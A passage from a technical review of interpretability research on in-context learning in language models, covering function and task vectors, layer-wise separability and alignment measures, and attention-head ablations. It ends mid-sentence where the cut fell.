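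Function vectors can sometimes be combined by addition. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country in a list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result should make a model name the capital of the last country. In GPT-J it did so 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from that task and 32% for ten demonstrations. When the task was to give the antonym of the last word, the same method succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 25% for demonstrations.

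### Measuring how well the states identify the task

If the demonstrations produce a vector for the task, query states from the same task should be similar, and those from different tasks should be far apart. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measure this with task-distance normalised variance, or TDNV. For each task $t$ they take $N$ prompts and record the query states $h_{i,t}$ at one layer. With $\bar h_t$ for their mean, the spread within the task is

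$$\mathrm{var}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_{i,t} - \bar h_t \rVert^2 ,$$

and the measure compares this spread with the distances between the means:

$$\mathrm{TDNV} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'} \rVert^2} .$$

Suppose two tasks each have a variance of 1 and their means are 2 apart. Each term is then (1 + 1)/(2 × 4) = 0.25. The sum counts the pair in both orders, so the TDNV is 0.5. The TDNV grows with the number of tasks, so it should be divided by the number of terms when comparing task sets of different sizes. Doubling every state leaves the TDNV unchanged, so it avoids the problem of growing norms, but it can still depend mostly on a few large coordinates.

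Jiang and colleagues used five tasks on letters, such as "next letter" and "to uppercase", and five on lists, such as "first item" and "length". Each task had 100 prompts, each with 15 demonstrations. In DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the TDNV fell through the early layers and rose in the later ones. They found the same U-shape in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, and in Mamba, which has no attention layers. A model with random weights had a flat curve, and the U-shape developed during training.

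The researchers also measured two kinds of accuracy at each layer. They measured task-vector accuracy by inserting that layer's state into a zero-shot prompt, as Hendel and colleagues did. They measured early-exit accuracy by applying the model's final classifier to a middle layer's state, much as the logit lens does. Task-vector accuracy rose as the TDNV fell, then dropped as the TDNV rose again. Early-exit accuracy stayed low until the TDNV began to rise, then climbed quickly. The layer with the lowest TDNV was also the best one for extracting a task vector, so researchers could find that layer without testing an insertion at every layer.

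At this layer, the query state may encode the task as "next letter" without yet favouring "d" after "c". A low TDNV therefore doesn't mean the state is close to the right answer. We should also expect some of the later rise in any model that answers correctly, because different letters have different answers, so the states within a task must spread apart before the output step.

More demonstrations lowered the TDNV at every layer. To explain this, Jiang and colleagues analysed a single layer of simplified linear attention with independent demonstrations. If $\mu(K)$ is the mean state with $K$ demonstrations, then

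$$\mu(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\mu(0) + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mu(\infty) .$$

One demonstration moves the mean halfway from its zero-shot position to its limit, four move it 80% of the way, and fifteen about 94%. In the real model, the remaining distance and the variance within a task both shrank roughly in proportion to $1/K$, as the analysis predicts. Repeating the same demonstrations left accuracy and TDNV almost unchanged.

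Inserting the mean of the task vectors from many prompts worked better than inserting individual vectors, which supports the idea of a shared vector. The mean contains little that is specific to one query or one set of demonstrations, so the useful part must be largely common to all of them. However, the tasks tested were all simple ones with letters and lists, and the result may not extend to a task such as judging film reviews.

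Demonstrations with wrong labels raised the TDNV. Accuracy hardly fell until about 40% of the labels were wrong, and the states of different tasks remained distinguishable up to that point. When all the labels were unrelated to their inputs, the U-shape disappeared. A wrong label late in the prompt raised the TDNV at the last token more than an early one, because correct demonstrations after an early wrong label partly made up for it.

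### Mixtures of known tasks

A short prompt may fit more than one task. "a → A" could mean "change to uppercase" or just "give a capital letter". Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe how a query state could represent this uncertainty. They trained small transformers on synthetic sequences, including rolls of biased dice, where the task was to infer which of the training dice had produced the rolls. They write the hidden state after token $s_t$ at position $t$ as

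$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t} ,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean state at that position, $\theta_k$ the vector of task $k$ and $\nu_{s_t}$ a vector for the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to one. In the experiments they approximated the probability of each task given the sequence so far. In a long sequence, one weight approaches 1, and the displacement becomes the same vector $\theta_k$ whatever the current token is.

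For example, with two equally common tasks, $\theta_2 = -\theta_1$ because the vectors are measured from the overall mean. If the first task has probability 0.8, the displacement is $0.8\,\theta_1 + 0.2\,\theta_2 = 0.6\,\theta_1$. More evidence for the first task moves the state further in the same direction.

Gibson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a small transformer they trained on Markov chains. They trained linear decoders on its task vectors, and the results suggest that the vectors encode how probable each chain is rather than the chain's transition probabilities.

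A mixture of known tasks can't represent every new task. Yan and colleagues found that models trained on enough different tasks could still predict sequences from new ones by using running statistics, such as how often each face of the die had come up. The models stored these statistics in directions nearly orthogonal to the task vectors, so a measure based only on distances to known task vectors would miss this kind of learning. The description in terms of task vectors and running statistics also failed for sequences with hidden brackets, where no short summary of the context is enough to predict the next bracket.

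Most of this evidence comes from models with only 6 to 16 layers. Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained language models and found that task representations were concentrated in the middle layers, which fits the TDNV results.

### A task vector as one combined demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration made by combining the original ones. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations and $\beta$ contains the weights, the combined demonstration has the input $X\beta$ and the output $Y\beta$. In their simplified linear transformer, the model would then estimate the task as the matrix

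$$W = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top .$$

This matrix has rank one, so $Wx$ is always a multiple of the same vector $Y\beta$. Such a matrix cannot swap most pairs of vectors. If $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$, both vectors are multiples of $Y\beta$, so $y = \lambda x$ for some number $\lambda$. Then $x = Wy = \lambda Wx = \lambda^2 x$, so $\lambda = \pm 1$ and $y = \pm x$.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing tasks with their inverses. In one mixed task, the model had to change lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase ones to lowercase. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, followed by those with a task vector:

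| Task | One direction | Reverse direction | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |

The uppercase task is the clearest example. The task vector usually produced the right letter but failed to distinguish between upper and lower case, while the model made no errors with demonstrations. The other mixed tasks are also harder with demonstrations, so only part of the drop is specific to task vectors. Copying letters (98%) and antonyms (73%) were exceptions, which Dong and colleagues link to the two solutions $y = x$ and $y = -x$. This explanation fits, but it only assumes that a word's antonym is its negative in the relevant space.

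The rank-one argument can't apply literally to the word vectors of a real model. It would also rule out changing 26 lowercase letters to 26 different uppercase ones, since all the outputs would lie on a single line, yet the task vector does this with 91% accuracy. Presumably the pretrained layers already encode the pairs of letters, and the task vector only has to select the operation. The failure on mixed tasks may also have a simpler explanation. Each task vector comes from a prompt that ends with one input, and if that input is a lowercase letter, the vector may represent "change to uppercase" instead of "change to the other case".

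The comparison with a single demonstration is only approximate too. In Llama-13B, a task vector in a zero-shot prompt and one real demonstration gave nearly the same accuracy on knowledge tasks (68.8% and 69.5%). On linguistic tasks, the task vector was much better (85.2% against 56.2%), which may be because a combination of ten demonstrations is more informative than any one of them. When Dong and colleagues inserted vectors at every arrow of a four-shot prompt, accuracy on the mixed tasks was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only and 67.2% with none.

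### Instructions and demonstrations

A model can also learn the task from an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". If there were one vector for each task, an instruction and demonstrations should both produce it. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by extending the method of Todd and colleagues to instructions. The study used about 50 datasets, mainly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and chose the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt.

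The vectors from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different heads, so the two mechanisms overlap only partly. The two sets of 20 heads had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even four is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from 1,024 heads would share only 0.4 on average.

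Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which could mean they contain different information. Davidson and colleagues checked this by adding the same vector twice, and in some cases this worked about as well. Part of the benefit therefore comes simply from making a larger shift.

Their results show that a vector extracted from demonstrations is a risky reference point for other prompts. A model could follow an instruction correctly while its query state is far from that vector, and the distance would then wrongly suggest that the model hadn't recognised the task. The results don't rule out a common representation that function vectors fail to capture.

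## Measuring separation and alignment layer by layer

An inserted task vector can be the same for every film review, so the information about which reviews are positive must come from elsewhere. The query states might already differ by class without any demonstrations, or the demonstrations might create the difference. To investigate this, Yang and colleagues measured the separability and alignment of the query states at every layer. Separability is how well a flat boundary can divide the states by their correct labels. Alignment is how closely the direction of that division matches the label-difference direction, which the output step uses to choose between the labels.

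### Accuracy cannot exceed separability

Suppose that $n$ queries have the correct label A or B, and let $h_i$ be the final query state of query $i$. A unit vector $w$ sorts the states by the sign of their dot product with it. The share of states that it puts on the right side is

$$S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\#\{i \in A : w \cdot h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : w \cdot h_i < 0\}\Big),$$

and the maximum separability $S^*$ is the largest value of $S(w)$ over all directions. Yang and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy cannot exceed $S^*$. The proof uses the label-difference direction, scaled to length one:

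$$\delta = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\lVert u_A - u_B \rVert} .$$

If the model answers an A query correctly, A has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. In particular, $u_A \cdot h_i \ge u_B \cdot h_i$, so $\delta \cdot h_i \ge 0$. If it answers a B query correctly, then $\delta \cdot h_i < 0$, counting ties as answers of A. Every correctly answered query is therefore on the right side of the boundary that $\delta$ defines, which gives

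$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; S(\delta) \;\le\; S^* .$$

The proof leaves out the final normalisation, but RMSNorm doesn't change any of these signs once its learned scales are part of the unembedding vectors.

Accuracy equals $S^*$ if one of the two labels has the highest logit for every query and $\delta$ is a direction of maximum separability. The first condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since a third token can have the highest logit without lowering accuracy when the model would otherwise have chosen the wrong label.

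For example, suppose the best direction sorts 90 of 100 queries correctly and $\delta$ sorts 70 correctly. For 20 of those 70, the word "great" has a higher logit than either label, so the accuracy is 50%. Of the 40 points between 90% and 50%, 20 are lost because $\delta$ is not the best direction and 20 because the model outputs "great" instead of a label.

With more than two labels, Yang and colleagues apply the same argument to each pair. Accuracy cannot exceed the average of the pairwise maximum separabilities, weighted by the number of queries in each pair. This bound can be loose. If a model ranked the right label second for every question in TREC, which has six labels, its accuracy would be zero, but the right label would still rank above four of the other five, so the bound would be at least 80%.

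### Why the measurement needs held-out queries

In practice, $S^*$ is often 100% whatever the states contain. If there are no more queries than dimensions and the states are linearly independent, the equations $w \cdot h_i = s_i$ have a solution for any choice of signs $s_i$, so some direction separates the states perfectly even if the labels are random. For example, suppose the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first has label A and the second B, the direction (1, −1) separates them. If both have label A, the direction (1, 1) puts both on the A side.

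This applies to the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who evaluated at most 1,000 queries per dataset, while the hidden states of Llama 2 70B have 8,192 coordinates. If the states are linearly independent, the theorem's upper bound on accuracy is 100%.

A more informative test is whether a boundary fitted to some queries also separates other queries. Yang and colleagues train a logistic classifier on half of the states and call its accuracy on the other half the separability score. This score is only a proxy for $S^*$.

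The classifier is scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* with default settings, which fit an intercept, so its boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin as the theorem requires. This can make the separability score too high. If A states lie around 3 on a line and B states around 1, the classifier can separate them perfectly with a boundary at 2, but $S^*$ is only 50% when the classes are equally common. The score can also be too low, because the classifier has limited data and minimises a penalised loss instead of the number of errors, so an accuracy above the score would not contradict the theorem.

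The default penalty also depends on the scale of the states, because smaller states need larger weights. Norms usually grow with depth, which could explain some of the score's rise over the early layers. Standardising the states first, with the means and standard deviations of the training half, would remove this effect.

The amount of data matters too. CB, one of the datasets, has only 56 validation examples, so each classifier was trained on fewer than 30 states.

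### Measures of alignment and spread

Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two centroids, $v_k$ the direction with the $k$-th largest variance among the centred states, and $\lambda_k$ the variance along it. Yang and colleagues calculate these measures at each layer:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Separability score | Accuracy of the logistic classifier on held-out states |
| Output alignment | Share of queries for which the logit lens ranks the correct label above every other token |
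| Singular alignment | $\max(\lvert\cos(v_1, \delta)\rvert,\ \lvert\cos(v_2, \delta)\rvert)$ |
| Variance-based alignment | $\mathrm{Var}(\delta \cdot h) \,/\, \sum_k \lambda_k$ |
| Mean-based alignment | $\delta \cdot (c_A - c_B) \,/\, s$, where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of $\delta \cdot h$ within the classes |
| Composite alignment | Variance-based alignment times mean-based alignment |
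| Effective dimension | $\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$ |

For datasets with more than two labels, the paper calculates each measure for every pair of labels and averages the results. The effective dimension measures how many directions the variance is spread over. It is 5 if five directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. The paper describes variance-based alignment as a proportion, but the formula in its appendix omits the division by the total variance.

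States can be separable without being aligned. For example, let $\delta$ = (1, 0), and suppose that at some layer the A states are (−1, 3) and (1, 1) and the B states are (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but the output step uses the first. If the later layers rotate all the states clockwise by 90 degrees, the A states become (3, 1) and (1, −1) and the B states become (−1, 1) and (−3, −1).

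| Measure | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum separability | 100% | 100% |
| Output alignment, with only two tokens | 50% | 100% |
| Singular alignment, using only $v_1$ | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Variance-based alignment | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Mean-based alignment | 0 | 4 |
| Composite alignment | 0 | 3.33 |
| Effective dimension | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The rotation raises the accuracy of the output step from 50% to 100% without making the classes any easier to separate.

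Singular and variance-based alignment don't use the queries' correct labels, so they would be high even if the model switched between "positive" and "negative" at random, because the states would still vary a lot along $\delta$. Mean-based alignment uses the labels and is negative if the two classes lie on the wrong sides. It is therefore the best evidence, apart from output alignment, that the model favours the right label.

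Another weakness of the variance-based measures is that a few very large coordinates can dominate them. If the rotated states had a third coordinate, unrelated to the task, with a variance of 10,000, variance-based alignment would fall from 0.83 to 0.0005 and the effective dimension would fall to about 1. Mean-based alignment would still be 4. A sudden change in effective dimension could therefore reflect a massive activation rather than a change in how the model represents the task.

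### Two stages

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma with 2 and 7 billion. They ran models with more than 10 billion parameters at a reduced 4-bit precision. Three of the six main datasets are for text classification (SST-2, TREC and SUBJ, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is subjective). The other three (SNLI, RTE and CB) are for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had eight randomly chosen demonstrations unless stated otherwise.

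In Llama 2 70B, the separability score rose quickly in the early layers while directional alignment stayed low. Then separability levelled off and all the measures of directional alignment rose sharply. The effective dimension increased at first and began to fall when alignment improved, which is consistent with the states concentrating along fewer directions. Without demonstrations, the effective dimension kept rising and alignment increased much less. The other six models showed similar patterns.

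The order of the two stages follows partly from the theorem, which applies to the logit lens at any layer, so output alignment can't be high while the classes remain inseparable. The delay between the stages is more interesting, with many layers at which a linear classifier could separate the classes but the output step couldn't yet.

The length of the delay depends on the task. Yang and colleagues decoded the main directions of variation at each layer into words to find out when the label words appear. On SST-2, the decoded words at layer 20 were unrelated to the task, and "negative" appeared at layer 21. On SUBJ, "objective" did not appear until layer 52 of 80. An average over datasets can therefore show a gradual rise even when the rise in each dataset is abrupt, so the datasets are worth plotting separately.

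They also tested which directions survived from one layer to the next by projecting each main direction at one layer onto the main directions at the next and measuring how much of its length remained. After the transition, most layers kept the directions that decoded to label words and removed unrelated ones. The last layers did the opposite, and output alignment fell slightly there, which is a reason to look for the highest alignment before the final layer.

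### Where the 80 points come from

Llama 2 70B answered 80.57% of the queries correctly with eight demonstrations and only 0.24% without any, but its separability scores differed little between the two conditions. Accuracy can be low either because the states are hard to separate or because the output step fails to use the separation. Since the states were almost as easy to separate without demonstrations, Yang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations improve accuracy mainly through alignment, which lets the output step use the separation better.

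This seems right, but "alignment" here covers both conditions of the theorem, and I think the first accounts for most of the 80 points. Guessing among the labels would give about 39% accuracy on these datasets. Zero-shot accuracy should be near that level if the only problem were that $\delta$ was unrelated to the correct labels. It was 0.24%, so another word almost always had a higher logit than the correct label.

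The earlier circuit study scored Llama 3 8B only on its choice among the labels, and four demonstrations raised accuracy by about 18 points. The models and datasets differ, but much of an 80-point gain clearly comes from the scoring rule.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) separate the two effects in a follow-up, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They define task recognition as identifying the possible labels and task learning as choosing the correct one. They measure task recognition by the share of answers that belong to the label set, whether right or wrong, so accuracy can't exceed this share. They conclude that poor zero-shot performance comes mainly from weak task recognition.

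They also divide the geometry in two. Let the columns of $U$ be the unembedding vectors of all the labels. The part of a vector $a$ that lies in the space they span is

$$P a = U (U^\top U)^{-1} U^\top a .$$

An attention head with a large $\lVert P a \rVert$ affects the label words as a group. The heads with the largest values are called task-recognition heads. Task-learning heads have projected outputs that lie mostly along the differences between the correct label and the wrong ones. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads lowered the share of answers that were in the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points but reduced that share by only about 10 points.

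*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical model with a similar division. Each stored memory's score is its similarity to the query plus a bias from the context. The context narrows down the relevant memories, and the query then selects one of them. The paper tests an approximation of this model on Llama 3 8B and reports that in-context learning follows the same pattern.

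### Changing the demonstrations

If the gain comes from alignment, changing the demonstrations should affect alignment more than separability. Yang and colleagues tested this in three ways.

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 hardly changed the separability score, but alignment improved steadily and the effective dimension fell. The two stages were visible at every number of demonstrations except zero.

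They also selected the demonstrations most similar to each query, measuring similarity by the distance between zero-shot states. Accuracy and alignment both increased, but the model didn't necessarily learn the task better. Similar reviews often have the same label, so this method probably puts more examples of the query's correct label in the prompt. A head that copied labels indiscriminately would then look more accurate.

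The third test replaced the labels with symbols, such as "@" for negative and "#" for positive. Accuracy fell and the late rise in alignment was weaker, although the effective dimension still rose and then fell. On SNLI, the decoded words included "False" from layer 24, but "@" and "#" appeared only at layer 45. On SST-2, "positive" appeared at layer 25 and "@" at layer 41. The ordinary label words remained among the decoded words up to the final layers.

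The symbol experiment is the clearest evidence that recognising a class and producing its label are different steps. Both steps involve the same word when the labels are ordinary, so one can't tell them apart. With symbols as labels, the model seems to represent the ordinary meaning first and the requested symbol 16 to 21 layers later. However, the decoded words come from the logit lens, which can miss information in the earlier layers.

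### Removing the smaller directions of variation

If the later layers improve alignment by removing irrelevant information, a researcher should be able to speed this up. Yang and colleagues kept only the ten main directions of variation at a given layer. With $\mu$ for the mean state and $V$ for the matrix whose columns are these ten directions, each state becomes

$$\tilde h_i = \mu + V V^\top (h_i - \mu) .$$

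Applying the output step directly to the new states improved accuracy by more than 10% in some layers, especially soon after the transition. In the final layers, accuracy still improved on SST-2, SUBJ, TREC and SNLI, but not on RTE or CB.

This procedure uses no correct labels, so the improvement can't come from fitting the labels. But it uses other queries in the dataset to find the ten directions, which the model can't do when it answers a single prompt. The accuracies also come from applying the output step at a middle layer, so they don't show that the model's final answers would improve if it continued from the simplified states.

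The number of directions needed depends on the number of labels. With two labels, keeping a single direction sometimes worked at least as well as keeping ten. On TREC, which has six labels, keeping only one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer. This is expected, because the centroids of six classes can differ in up to five independent directions.

### Removing attention heads

Yang and colleagues next tested which attention heads produce each stage. They scored previous-token heads by how much attention each token in a query pays to the token before it, and induction heads by how much attention the final colon pays to the demonstrations' labels. For each dataset and model, they set the outputs of the top 10% of heads of one kind to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from outside both groups. The results for Llama 2 70B are in the paper's main text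 and those for the other models in its appendix. All are average accuracies over the six datasets with eight demonstrations:

| Model | No heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
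| Llama 3 8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |
| Gemma 2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |

Removing random heads did little harm in the three largest models but lowered the scores of the four smaller ones by 27 to 38 points. Much of the damage from removing previous-token heads in the smaller models may therefore come from losing a tenth of all heads, regardless of what those heads do. The results for the larger models are better evidence that previous-token heads in particular matter.

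Removing the two kinds of heads also had different effects on the geometry. Removing the previous-token heads substantially reduced separability and affected mean-based alignment, and therefore composite alignment, but changed singular and variance-based alignment little. Removing the induction heads lowered all the alignment measures but left separability largely intact. This fits the roles of the two kinds of heads in the three-step circuit.

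However, previous-token heads are not specific to in-context learning. Removing them from zero-shot runs also reduced separability and alignment, while removing induction heads had almost no effect, since the prompt had no examples to copy from. The previous-token heads probably help the model read the review.

The 2.50% accuracy without induction heads needs the same care as the zero-shot result, because a model that had lost only the ability to choose between labels would still guess correctly about 39% of the time. The model without these heads must be producing other words or systematically choosing the wrong label. The follow-up study supports the explanation that it produces other words. In Llama 3 8B, removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing task-recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped strongly. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about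 the top 20% for task recognition, but only in the top 50% for task learning. Induction heads therefore seem to help the model use the label words more than they help it pick the right one.

It is also debatable whether these are really induction heads, because the score used here counts any head that attends to the labels from the final colon. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used a stricter test, based on repeated sequences of random tokens. It compared induction heads with the heads that contribute most to function vectors, in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. To remove a head, Yin and Steinhardt replaced its output with its average instead of zero, which disturbs the model less. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about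 as little as removing random heads. Part of the collapse to 2.50% could therefore come from heads that attend to labels but do more than copy them.

### When there is no correct label to copy

Yang and colleagues repeated the removals on a dataset of famous people, where the model had to name a person's profession. None of the four demonstrations had the correct profession as its label.

| Model | No heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Induction heads removed |
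|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.78% | 1.11% | 37.78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.11% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.89% | 15.56% | 6.67% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.00% | 26.67% | 25.56% |

In Llama 2 70B, removing the induction heads now lowered accuracy by 20 points instead of 78. The paper interprets this as evidence that induction heads are most useful when the correct label is in the prompt. It also reports similar results for the other models, but they are less consistent than this suggests. In Llama 3 8B, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing the previous-token heads. In Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2B, removing either set reduced accuracy to zero.

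The induction heads still matter here, although they can't copy the answer. Copying "singer" and "politician" may make all professions more likely, including "athlete", which would again be task recognition. With only 90 test queries, a difference of one point is a single answer, so the small differences mean little.

### Induction-head outputs as task vectors

If induction heads mainly make the label words more likely, their combined output should also help on a prompt without demonstrations. Yang and colleagues used 50 eight-shot prompts to build a vector from the top induction heads, following Todd and colleagues' method for function vectors. They added it to the zero-shot query states at layer 30 of Llama 2 70B, and accuracy rose substantially on the queries not used to build the vector.

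The same vector can help the model classify both positive and negative reviews because the two classes are already separable without demonstrations. An average over many prompts contains copies of both labels, so it can raise the scores of both label words. The existing difference between the states can then determine which label the model predicts, with help from the later layers.

This approach does not recover everything a shared vector can do. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, added vectors to the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the accuracy over seven tasks. A sum of selected head outputs reached 37.30%, while a vector trained directly to produce the correct answers reached 83.49%, slightly more than eight demonstrations did. The trained vector had the advantage of labelled training data, so it doesn't represent what demonstrations do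 to the model. But it shows that an extracted vector may perform poorly because of the extraction method.

They also found that later layers transform an added vector in a largely linear way. A vector added early mostly rotates towards the unembedding vectors of task-related words, while one added late mostly changes in length. A task vector added early may therefore have low alignment at that layer but still improve alignment at the output.

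### Repeating the measurement

The method applies only to classification with single-token labels, because longer and open-ended answers have no single label-difference direction. Yang, Cho and Inoue found that task-learning heads gave better task vectors than task-recognition heads for writing positive or negative film reviews, so conclusions about classification may not carry over to generation.

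For a suitable dataset, one can repeat the study as follows:

1. Collect several hundred queries for each label, and prepare each one with eight demonstrations and with none. Keep the labels in the demonstrations balanced and add a control text of similar length.
2. Save the state of the final colon after every layer. Record both the model's actual answer and its preferred answer among the labels.
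3. Move the learned scales of the final normalisation into the unembedding vectors, normalise the saved states, and calculate $\delta$ for each pair of labels.
4. Divide the queries into a training half and a test half, using the same division at all layers and in both conditions. Standardise the states with the training half, fit the logistic classifier, and record its accuracy on the test half. Repeat this with several random divisions.
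5. Shuffle the training labels and fit the classifier again. On balanced classes its test accuracy should fall to about chance. If it stays above chance on average over many shuffles, the correct labels are probably still reaching the classifier during training.
6. Calculate the alignment measures and the effective dimension, with and without the largest coordinates. Plot each dataset separately before averaging.
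7. Compare the accuracy gain over the whole vocabulary with the gain among the labels only. The first includes learning which words to use, while the second measures the choice between them.
8. To test particular heads, remove them and compare the results with those from several random sets of the same size. Try average outputs as well as zeros, and report how many answers still belong to the label set.

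## Testing whether the geometry predicts accuracy

A distance measure is a useful sign of in-context learning only if it changes with the model's answers. But some measures agree with the answers by definition, and others may agree only because both the geometry and the accuracy change as demonstrations are added to the prompt.

### Agreement that the definition guarantees

At the final layer, the projection of the normalised query state onto the label-difference direction is the logit margin divided by a constant, so its sign always matches the model's choice between the two labels. This match provides no evidence about in-context learning, because it would also hold for a model with random weights.

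A weaker version of the problem affects earlier layers. If the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, the final margin is the margin at layer $\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add, $m_L = m_\ell + r$. If $m_\ell$ has a variance of 16 across queries, $r$ has a variance of 9, and the two are unrelated, then the correlation between $m_\ell$ and $m_L$ is $\sqrt{16/25} = 0.8$, even though the later layers do not use the earlier margin. As $\ell$ approaches the last layer, $r$ shrinks and the correlation approaches 1. Addition alone would therefore produce a correlation that rises with depth.

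Testing whether distance predicts accuracy is more informative when the prediction could have failed. To set up such a test, researchers can measure distance at layers well before the output, use answer vectors that play no role in the output step (such as centroids), or test on tasks that weren't used to choose the measure.

### An early study of similarity between prompts

Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, avoided the circularity by testing whether hidden states contained information the model needs for the answer. Each of their 256 prompts listed points from one of 16 lines and ended with a point missing its second coordinate. Two points determine a line, so they treated any further points, up to six, as demonstrations.

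A model needs the slope of the line to fill in the missing number. The researchers built a matrix with a 1 for every pair of prompts whose lines had the same slope and a 0 for every other pair. They correlated this matrix with the cosine similarities between the prompts' standardised hidden states. In Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, the correlation rose as the number of points increased, in every layer they examined except the first. A logistic classifier also decoded the slope better with more points, and the models' numerical errors were smaller when it did.

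In a second task, the models had to work out what a person was doing from a few sentences, some of them irrelevant. Giving the models one worked example raised their accuracy and shifted their attention towards the relevant sentence. The share of attention on that sentence correlated with accuracy in both models.

These results fit the idea that demonstrations improve the representation of relevant information, but the first task has two weaknesses. Each prompt's vector combined the states of all its tokens, so a prompt with eight points gave the classifier more token states to draw on than a prompt with two. The lack of any rise in the first layer suggests this isn't the whole explanation. The link between slope information and error also comes from comparing prompts with different numbers of points, and almost anything that improves with more points would correlate with the error. Yousefi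 and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate causal circuits.

### Labels taken from the model's own states

A larger study defines its tasks so that the model can't simply recognise most of them. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, first run a model on many sentences and average the hidden states over each sentence's tokens at a chosen layer. They then choose a direction $w$ and label sentence $i$ by the side on which its average state $h_i$ falls:

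$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They used eight directions. One came from a logistic classifier trained on the dataset's own labels, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. The other seven were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. Principal components are directions ordered by how much the states vary along them, from a lot along the first to hardly at all along the 512th. Eight directions in each of five layers gave 40 tasks for each model and dataset.

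The prompt presents the task as a neurofeedback experiment. It lists sentences, each followed by a score of 0 or 1, and the model has to predict the next score. Each prompt has 500 sentences, so a single run gives a prediction for every number of preceding examples. The researchers ran 100 sequences for each task and repeated them with 0 and 1 swapped to cancel out any preference for one digit. They compared only the logits of "0" and "1", so a model couldn't lose accuracy by producing another word, as often happens in the zero-shot results of Yang and colleagues.

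The experiments tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on ETHICS-commonsense, a dataset of everyday moral judgements. They also tested Qwen3 4B on five datasets, including SST-2. Accuracy rose with the number of examples when the labels came from the classifier's direction or one of the first eight components, but rose much less for components 32, 128 and 512. The models could therefore learn an unnamed rule from examples, but mainly when the rule followed a direction along which their states already varied a lot.

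The direction $w$ separates the classes perfectly at the layer used to define them, so measuring separability there would be circular. Xiong and colleagues instead measured it at the final layer, on states averaged over the sentence, whereas the model predicts the score from a later token. The average must exclude the score token, which would reveal the label. It probably did, because including that token should have made all eight kinds of task look easy to separate, and three did not.

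### Capacity, radius, dimension and signal-to-noise ratio

The study describes each class as a manifold, which here just means the cloud of states that share a label. Its main measure is manifold capacity. Kirsanov and colleagues explain capacity through random projections. Project the states of $P$ classes onto a random subspace with $D$ dimensions. If $D$ is small, the clouds overlap. As $D$ grows, it becomes likely that a flat boundary can separate a randomly chosen class from the rest, and $D^*$ is the point where this change happens. The capacity is

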